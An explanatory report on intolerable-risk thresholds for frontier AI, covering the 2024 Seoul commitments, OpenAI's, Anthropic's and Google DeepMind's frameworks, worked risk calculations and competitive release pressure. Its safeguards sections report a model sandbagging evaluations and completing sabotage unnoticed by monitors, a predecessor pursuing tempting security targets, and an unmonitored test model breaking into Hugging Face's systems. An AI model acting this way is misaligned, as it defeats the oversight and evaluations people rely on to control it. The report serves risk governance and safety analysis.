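# Intolerable risk thresholds for frontier AI and the competitive pressure to release models that cross them

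## Frontier models, severe harms and the 2024 Seoul commitments

An intolerable-risk threshold is a level of risk that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer sets in advance. The developer says it will not release a model above that level, or develop it further, unless it can reduce the risk enough. The idea took its present form at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds for their most capable models and to hold back any model they could not keep below them. The promise is voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them. Several of the companies sell similar products to the same customers, so one that keeps its promise may lose business to one that does not.

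### Frontier models and the ways developers release them

Thresholds concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* explains that a general-purpose model can do many kinds of work in many settings, producing text, images or audio that people adapt to their own needs. A program that only plays chess is not general-purpose, however well it plays. The best-known model families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. No model stays at the frontier permanently. GPT-4 was released in March 2023 and for roughly a year topped the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into a single score, but it is old and weak by the standards of late 2026.

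A model is stored as a file containing a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that its predictions improve, then trains it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Anyone with a copy of the finished file and enough computers can run the model. Theft of the weights is therefore a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see how the stolen copy is used.

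A developer's staff usually start using a model to write code or run experiments once it is trained, or even during training. This internal use already carries some risk, because the model can do damage inside the company and an intruder can steal its weights.

In a limited release, the developer gives access only to customers it has chosen or checked. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers; in testing, the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A general release lets anyone who signs up use the model through a website or programming interface. The weights stay on computers the developer controls, so it can still block requests, watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model.

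A developer can release the same model with different safeguards for different users. Safeguards are measures that reduce the danger of a capability, such as refusals, monitoring, restricted access and security of the weights. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations only. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's survey of that month's releases, describes Mythos as the same underlying model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold may therefore still argue that the model is safe to release because safeguards prevent the public from using the dangerous capability.

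That argument is much harder to make for an open-weight release. The developer publishes the model's weights, as the Chinese company Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Anyone can then copy the weights, alter them and strip out the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall them, even if testers discover a dangerous ability a month later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, says misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to a summary by IISD, a research institute on sustainable development.

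### The harms in question

Developers write thresholds mainly for four kinds of harm.

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model could give someone without specialist training the kind of step-by-step help that used to require an expert.
- **Cyberattacks.** A model could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, faster than defenders can repair them and for attackers who lack the skill themselves.
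- **Loss of control.** A model could pursue ends its developer did not intend, and deceive its overseers, get round its safeguards or copy itself to other machines in order to do so.
- **Automated AI research.** A model could take over the work of building its successors, so that capabilities grow faster than people can test them or prepare for them.

There is already considerable evidence that AI can help with cyberattacks. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities autonomously, and that partner organisations had been using it to find and fix bugs before any public release. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing does not prove that the model caused the rise, and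 the organisations disclosed these flaws publicly, but attackers want the same ability to find them. Underground marketplaces also sell cruder, ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Automated AI research differs from the other risks because writing a good training program doesn't itself hurt anyone. The worry is about the consequences, particularly whether people could still notice and correct mistakes if each generation of models arrived faster than the one before.

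*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, gives a longer list of risks that can become intolerable, including persuasion, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. The first draft, from November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious people might exploit. Raman, Madkour and colleagues widened it after workshops with people from industry, government, academia and civil society. They argued that focusing on spectacular and partly futuristic dangers lets developers neglect harms that AI already causes, and that the most likely damage will build up gradually as models spread through critical services.

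They may well be right about the neglect, but it is less clear that a threshold is the right tool for the harms they add. Stopping a release makes sense when the danger comes from a particular model and a test can reveal it beforehand. Discrimination in hiring or lending accumulates over many models and thousands of customers' decisions, so it is hard to name the one release that a developer should have stopped. The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that Raman and colleagues reviewed centre on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous capabilities, and only some include persuasion and deception.

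### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit, held on 21 and 22 May 2024, followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. On its first day the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of the signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Samsung Electronics and Naver of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* emphasised that a Chinese company was among them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

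Some of this was existing practice. OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023, and its head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, presented the commitments as a way of spreading such policies. Seoul added a promise by every signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. A safety framework is a policy that sets out which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model shows them.

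Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in full by AGORA, a company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. It defines thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explains how it chose them, and gives concrete examples of situations in which the risk would be intolerable. It also monitors how close each model comes to the thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company applies its safeguards and may continue only if it assesses that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, would stay below the threshold.

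If no safeguards are good enough, the companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This covers development as well as release, so on a plain reading a company could not meet the commitment by restricting an intolerably dangerous model to its own staff.

Other parts of the text are less strict. Each company does its own assessments. Trusted actors contribute to the thresholds, but these include home governments only "as appropriate". A company may withhold sensitive commercial information from the public if the harm to the company from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society, but it should still share the details with trusted actors. There is no penalty for breaking the commitments. The signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, as long as they publish the change and their reasons.

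The Seoul commitments do not mention competitors, so no clause excuses a company because a rival has already released an equally dangerous model. Read literally, they bind each signatory whatever the others do. However, they also allow companies wide latitude to change their approach. A company could later add an exception for competition to its own framework, publish its reasons, and claim with some plausibility that it was still acting within the commitments.

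The British government published many endorsements with the announcement. Most were warm, but the reservations are more informative. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds needed to be interoperable, so that each developer's threshold would also protect the others. If the sixteen companies each set their own thresholds, they could all keep their commitments and still disagree about whether the same model was safe to release.

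Governments took up part of that problem the next day. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union said they planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds, and aimed to have proposals ready before the French summit. They named two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, whether by deception, by circumventing safeguards, or by a model replicating and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

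In Seoul, companies and governments made different promises about risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would work together on where risks become severe. The countries' thresholds would mark the point at which a developer should start worrying. Governments left it to the companies to set the thresholds at which a developer must stop.

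The membership also differed. China took part in the summit but is not listed among the countries behind the ministerial statement, so Zhipu had accepted the company commitments although its home government had not joined the parallel statement by states. The United States did join. Raman and colleagues read the governments' declaration as a sign that states were willing to challenge limits the industry had set for itself. Yet in February 2025, shortly before the French summit, they still found no common definition, scale or policy for deciding which risks are intolerable. The closest regulatory example they could cite was a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose drafters wanted developers to state the conditions under which they would not proceed.

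### Who builds frontier models, and how often they release them

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take turns having the most capable model, and Meta also releases models regularly. All four signed the Seoul commitments. According to Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Epoch AI also finds that the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max in November, was not among the original sixteen signatories.

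Developers now respond to one another's releases within days. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on Tuesday, Meta and Google followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. According to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that everyone was speeding up, partly because people were coming back from their summer holidays. November was even busier, with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all releasing new flagship models within ten days.

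*एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), from the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, counts 44 major models released by four American companies between January and 18 November 2026: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Twelve of them appeared in the last six weeks of that period. The count includes light models for everyday tasks as well as flagships, so it overstates how often a developer faces a serious decision about a threshold. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026) covers three new model families released that year, in April, July and September. Even on that stricter count, a new family arrived every two or three months.

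The time a model spends in the lead is probably a better guide to the pressure. According to figures in The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times after GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures are for models, so some of the changes may be a company overtaking its own earlier model. Still, a developer that delays a flagship model by two months to improve its safeguards has to expect that a competitor will be in the lead by the time it releases the model.

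It must also expect customers to notice. Between 20 April and 22 November 2026, the average active business user's weekly requests to OpenAI's frontier models grew 3.5 times, while requests to all its models grew 1.4 times. Businesses are moving their work to the most capable models, which are also the most likely to reach a threshold first.

The companies made their commitments in Seoul before any of them had to give up a release to keep them. Would a developer still keep its commitment if its newest model crossed an intolerable risk threshold, it could not yet make the model safe enough, and it knew that a rival with a comparable model was only a few weeks behind?

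## What an intolerable-risk threshold is

The Seoul commitments refer to "severe risks" that, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "intolerable". To apply this, a company must decide how large a harm must be to count as severe, how far safeguards must reduce the danger, and who may declare the remaining risk unacceptable.

### Severe, mitigated, intolerable

The Seoul text gives no figure for severity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set a much lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. The risks covered there include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. A cyberattack that caused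 $20 billion of damage would count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but not under the *Preparedness Framework*.

A threshold requires more than a large possible harm. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of about 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear weapons do not, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and OpenAI cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting. A company may therefore lack a threshold for a danger only because it has no good way to measure it.

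OpenAI also dropped persuasion in 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society has a part to play but did not think this excused OpenAI, which had previously set a Critical threshold for content that could persuade almost anyone. The legal framework does list harmful manipulation but sets no capability levels for it, and OpenAI suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

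OpenAI treats a risk as adequately mitigated when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it attaches no probability to that phrase. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges the 2025 text clearly better than the previous version, but says it still "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards mostly leave out how sure the company has to be. OpenAI's staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach separately for each release, so nobody reading the framework can tell in advance which result would stop a launch.

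OpenAI's leadership, which also runs the business that wants to sell the model, makes the final decision on whether a risk is intolerable. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### Likelihood and size together

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In the simplest calculation, one multiplies the size of each possible harm by its chance of happening and adds up the results:

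$$R = \sum_i p_i h_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance of a particular outcome in a given year and $h_i$ is the harm it would do. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths gives an expected ten deaths a year, the same as a technology that reliably kills ten people a year. Few people would regard these as the same risk. A society might accept ten deaths a year from something very useful and still refuse to risk 10,000 lives at once, so a risk threshold usually specifies both a size of harm and the highest acceptable chance of a harm that large.

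OpenAI's definition of severe harm specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it estimates both severity and probability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but the levels it publishes for those dangers describe what a model can do without giving a probability.

### Thresholds on computing power, capability, risk and harm

A compute threshold applies to any model whose training used more than a set amount of calculation. Such thresholds are convenient for deciding which models a law covers, because the developer can work out the figure before training starts, without running any tests. But the figure is a poor guide to danger, since a threshold would cover a large but less capable model and miss a small one with unexpectedly strong abilities. OpenAI observed in 2025 that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with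 less training than earlier methods needed. Its framework therefore also covers distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their abilities jump unexpectedly.

Most developers use capability thresholds, which name something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known weapon. Testers can check for the capability before anyone outside the company has access to the model. They cannot tell from the result how many people would try to make the weapon, or whether the safeguards would stop them. They may also miss the capability itself. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better prompts and better tools to connect to it.

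With a risk threshold, the developer would set the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. This comes closest to the Seoul wording and allows comparison between very different dangers. But the probability has to be estimated. No laboratory test can show that a model adds a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an epidemic, because that chance depends on how many people want to cause one, how competent they are and what else is available to them.

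The last option is to act once a certain kind of harm has occurred. A harm threshold requires no forecast, and it can reveal mistakes in all the other kinds of threshold. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The break-in showed that this judgement of risk was wrong. Learning this way may be acceptable when the harm is a break-in,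 but a company that acted only after the first engineered epidemic would be acting too late.

### Reaching a capability and accepting a residual risk

When people say that a model has "crossed the line", they could mean either that it has reached a dangerous capability or that the danger remaining after safeguards is unacceptable. OpenAI deals with these in separate documents. Its staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group then decides whether the model has reached the threshold, has not reached it, or needs closer study, for instance by outside experts or in a biology laboratory.

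If the model has reached the threshold, a Safeguards Report follows. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the residual risk. OpenAI looks separately at malicious users and at a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. For malicious users, the company may argue that the model refuses and is hard to trick, that monitors will catch abuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it may argue that the model cannot act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that it cannot do damage from where it runs. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions.

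An invented example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding alone, so the expected rate is one attack a century. Now suppose a model raises the chance to one in 100 for anyone who gets its full help. If it helps all of them, the expected rate is one attack a year. If safeguards stop 99 of the 100 from getting that help, the rate falls to about 0.02 a year, or one attack every fifty years. The model's capability is the same in both cases, and a test without safeguards would give the same result, but the risk differs by a factor of fifty. Even with safeguards, the model doubles the original risk, and no evaluation of the model can settle whether that is tolerable.

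OpenAI notes that failing an easy automated test can rule out a dangerous capability, but passing it does not prove that the model has the capability. To leave a margin of safety, the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show otherwise. It did so with Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, more than three weeks before the company concluded that the model had it.

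### The thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's current levels come from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented this version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements for safeguards. When OpenAI (2026) published its legal framework in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the gravest risks. Reports of a rewrite began on 18 August, when OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from December 2023. That description understates the changes OpenAI made in 2025, when it dropped the Low and Medium levels and replaced several of the categories.

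Version 2 appears to be still in force in December 2026, since announcing a future change does not replace the existing text. OpenAI applied version 2's wording to Astra in September. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public, but it reads as an account of procedures, not a new set of thresholds.

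OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. High means a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical means it opens a new route "with no ready precedent". In the table, a zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

| Area and level | What the model can do | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | Gives people with basic relevant training "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, so that they can make known threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before external release |
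| Biological and chemical, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat through connected equipment, without human intervention | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity, High | Automates entire operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Security controls, safeguards against misuse for external release, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use |
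| Cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | The same halt |
| AI self-improvement, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls |
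| AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace | The same halt |

At High, the main duty is to have safeguards ready before release. At Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it intends to release the model, and it must stop development until it has decided what those safeguards are. OpenAI therefore controls when development can resume. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists similar commitments by other developers to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the mitigations are in place.

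In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, so version 2 refers to a worked-out standard only for High. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached Critical and described the safeguards the company thought necessary at that level. OpenAI can fairly say that it delayed parts of the model's development while it built those safeguards. But it published its description of them together with its verdict that Astra met the requirement, so outsiders had no earlier Critical standard to compare the model against.

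The legal framework's second and third tiers for cyberattacks, and for biological and chemical weapons, repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical descriptions almost word for word. Yet the legal framework counts 50 deaths as severe harm, while the Preparedness Framework requires thousands. If OpenAI had derived its capability levels from a particular amount of harm, the much lower harm line would probably have led to lower capability levels. It seems more likely that the company first chose recognisable steps in ability, and that the definition of severe harm mainly determines which subjects get a threshold.

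Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which resemble OpenAI's High and Critical levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it can give people with a basic technical education significant help with known weapons. CB-2 is about helping expert teams with some resources develop novel weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters. A model at CB-1 needs safeguards on its use, such as automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges, and protection against theft of its weights. The two companies' levels are not interchangeable. A model that could run a laboratory by itself and produce a regulated pathogen would be Critical for OpenAI even if it invented nothing new.

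Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. They mark the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to mitigate it. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for weapons of mass destruction when it helps actors with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because this definition includes the likelihood and severity of harm, testers must also estimate how people would use the model. Before general release of such a model, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough in its intended use. Despite the shared word "Critical", the weapons level is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one, and reaching it leads to safeguards and a review, not an automatic halt.

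### A dangerous model with working safeguards

Astra is the clearest real case of a model that crossed a capability line but that its developer considered safe to release. In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, combined them into a working attack, and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical definition and that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. These conclusions are compatible. The Seoul test also concerns the risk that remains after safeguards, so Astra's danger without them did not by itself mean that the release broke the promise.

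The evidence on whether the safeguards hold is mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker would still face separate classifiers and account monitoring, but the calculation shows why OpenAI cannot rely on refusals alone.

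OpenAI also tested whether the models would misbehave by giving them very hard hacking tasks and leaving tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw this mostly when Astra was instructed to do it, and found Astra better behaved overall. But a safety argument that depends on monitoring weakens as models learn to evade it, even if their capability scores don't change.

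### A modest model that nobody can recall

A model that is below every capability threshold while it runs on its developer's computers, and so requires no safeguards, may cross one when the developer publishes its weights, because its capability then includes whatever others can add to it. OpenAI says that publishing weights may require a new assessment, in which testers should try retraining the model as an attacker would.

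Even if a model passes its tests before its weights are published, the result is only a lower bound on its abilities, based on the methods available that day. The weights will still be in circulation when someone finds a better way to draw out those abilities. None of the three arguments that OpenAI uses against malicious users would hold after publication, because people can remove the refusals, nobody monitors private use, and nobody controls who has access. Once the model's abilities grow past the threshold, these safeguards would do nothing to reduce the risk.

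A capability threshold can cover this case if the developer applies it to the abilities the model is likely to have over the years in which people will use it. The developer then needs a larger safety margin than it would for a model it could withdraw. A developer that tests only the model's current abilities could comply fully with its framework and still release a model it would have refused to release a year later.

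### A small risk and a billion users

A tiny risk per user can become severe when a model has many users, but it also matters how the harm is distributed. If a model has a billion users and one in 100 million would try to build a weapon with its help, that is ten people. A capability threshold suits this problem well because any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and testers can find out beforehand whether the model would help.

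If the model instead gave each user a one-in-200,000 chance of dying each year, for example through bad medical advice, it would kill 5,000 people a year. That total reaches the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But it would probably not qualify for a threshold, because OpenAI tracks harms that are immediate or beyond remedy, whereas these deaths would happen one at a time and the company could correct the model once it noticed them. The figures in its legal framework don't cover this pattern either, because they refer to a single incident.

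Testing before release would help little here. A developer would have to follow about 600,000 people for a year without one such death to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 200,000. At that rate, a billion users would mean around 14 deaths a day. A harm threshold, backed by collecting reports after release and a rule for withdrawing the model, would reveal the danger far sooner than any capability test, provided that people could trace the deaths to the model.

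## How a threshold can be set

OpenAI's capability levels give no probability of harm, so readers cannot tell whether the company would accept a one-in-100 yearly chance of a catastrophe or only one in a million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance, including some credit for its definition of severe harm. Most of the industry has the same gap. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, whereas established standards call for an explicit method for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

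*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that a regulator or developer first state how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level and make those its capability thresholds. The developer then judges each new model mainly by the capability thresholds, because it can measure a capability far more reliably than the chance of a catastrophe.

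### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

A number for tolerable risk has to refer to a particular kind of harm, over a particular period and in a particular place. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit a company's planning cycle, but point out that a weapons project may take several years and would then fall outside that period. They also think the threshold may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since developers sell their models everywhere.

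The number of dangers that a limit covers also matters. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the previous total of 90. A developer that sets separate limits for biological attacks and cyberattacks likewise accepts the sum of those risks, even if it never calculates it.

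The next step is to build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to the harm. A technology with so many uses can't be modelled completely, so Koessler and colleagues would begin with a few important scenarios. The developer then looks for the level of ability at which the risk in those scenarios would pass the limit without safeguards, and that level becomes the capability threshold. In 2024 the companies mostly asked whether an ability could possibly lead to large-scale harm. Koessler and colleagues warn that leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for instance if malicious people have no access to the model or society has improved its defences.

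Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for setting a limit on harm. The people who would suffer from an attack are mostly not the developer's customers, and a limit on harm takes them into account. A capability threshold, by contrast, may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. A common unit such as expected deaths lets a developer be equally strict about biology and hacking, though they concede that risk estimates would allow this even without a threshold. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. And a regulator that sets only the limit leaves developers free to find better or cheaper safeguards, instead of writing current methods into law.

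Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that the risk estimates are poor. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about who might want to attack and how. Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has too many consequences for its maker to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues accept this but think it only means that regulators must specify which effects count. They would start with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held responsible.

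Fixing the limit in advance also gives a company a reason to understate the risk, because it can no longer move the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate stages of an attack, so that none of them can adjust their estimate to reach a convenient total. That should help, but the company still controls who makes the estimates unless a regulator chooses the assessors or makes its own estimate.

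Because of these weaknesses, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing one might require a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outsiders involved. A developer could also keep a capability threshold where it is despite an unfavourable risk estimate, if it had good reason to distrust the estimate. This is sensible given how rough the estimates are, but it also gives developers back some of the discretion that the fixed limit was supposed to remove.

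### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a society decides that a model may add at most a one-in-10,000 chance a year of a mass-casualty attack, and that 20 groups a year attempt one. If $T$ is the tolerated addition, $N$ the number of attempts and $\Delta p$ the amount by which the model raises each attempt's chance of success, then, as long as the chances are small,

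$$N \times \Delta p \le T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta p \le \frac{1/10{,}000}{20} = \frac{1}{200{,}000}.$$

No test can measure a rise of one in 200,000 directly, so the developer has to break the attack into stages to get a usable capability threshold. Suppose the model helps only with planning, and that a group with a good plan has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting through everything else, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. A model that raised the chance of producing a good plan from 30% to 80% would then raise the chance of a successful attack by half of one in 100,000, or one in 200,000. The capability threshold is therefore a rise of 50 percentage points in planning success, which testers can look for by comparing volunteers who have the model with volunteers who have only the internet.

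Now change only the number of attempts.

| Attempts a year | Most the model may add to each attempt's chance of success | Largest tolerable rise in planning success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | No limit: even a rise from 0% to 100% would be tolerable |
| 20 | 1 in 200,000 | 50 percentage points |
| 200 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 5 percentage points |

The same model, with the same test results, could be harmless in the first row and intolerable in the third. The developer is poorly placed to know which row applies, because that depends on the number of attempts, which is information an intelligence agency might have. The one-in-100,000 chance for the later stages matters just as much and is no easier to determine.

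The number of attempts may not even stay the same once the model is out. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a version of the calculation in which AI can change the number of attacks, the success rate and the damage per success:

$$\Delta E[H] = N_{\text{AI}}\, p_{\text{AI}}\, h_{\text{AI}} - N_0\, p_0\, h_0$$

The terms marked 0 describe the world without the model, and $h$ is the harm from one successful attack. In the invented example, suppose the model raised planning success to 80% and its reputation led 20 more groups to attempt an attack. Those extra attempts alone would add a risk of 1.6 in 10,000 a year, which is more than the whole allowance.

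Real estimates of biological risk are about as imprecise as the invented ones. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, estimated that an accidental release from a laboratory could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Raman and colleagues note that critics heavily contested even that range because it rested on so many assumptions. Experts also misjudge AI models' abilities. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity expected AI to match top virology teams at troubleshooting only after 2030, but later testing found that it already had.

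### An attempt with real models

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to apply Koessler's method to biological attacks and cyberattacks. For biology, they laid out six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, but went no further. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages, where the obstacle is information, and hardly cover the later ones, where the obstacles are materials and hands-on skill. The researchers did not estimate the number of attempts or the deaths from a successful attack, because they judged the evidence too thin for any defensible threshold.

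One calculation for cyberattacks starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It puts the added cost of open public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview at about $68 billion a year. To bring that added cost below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them.

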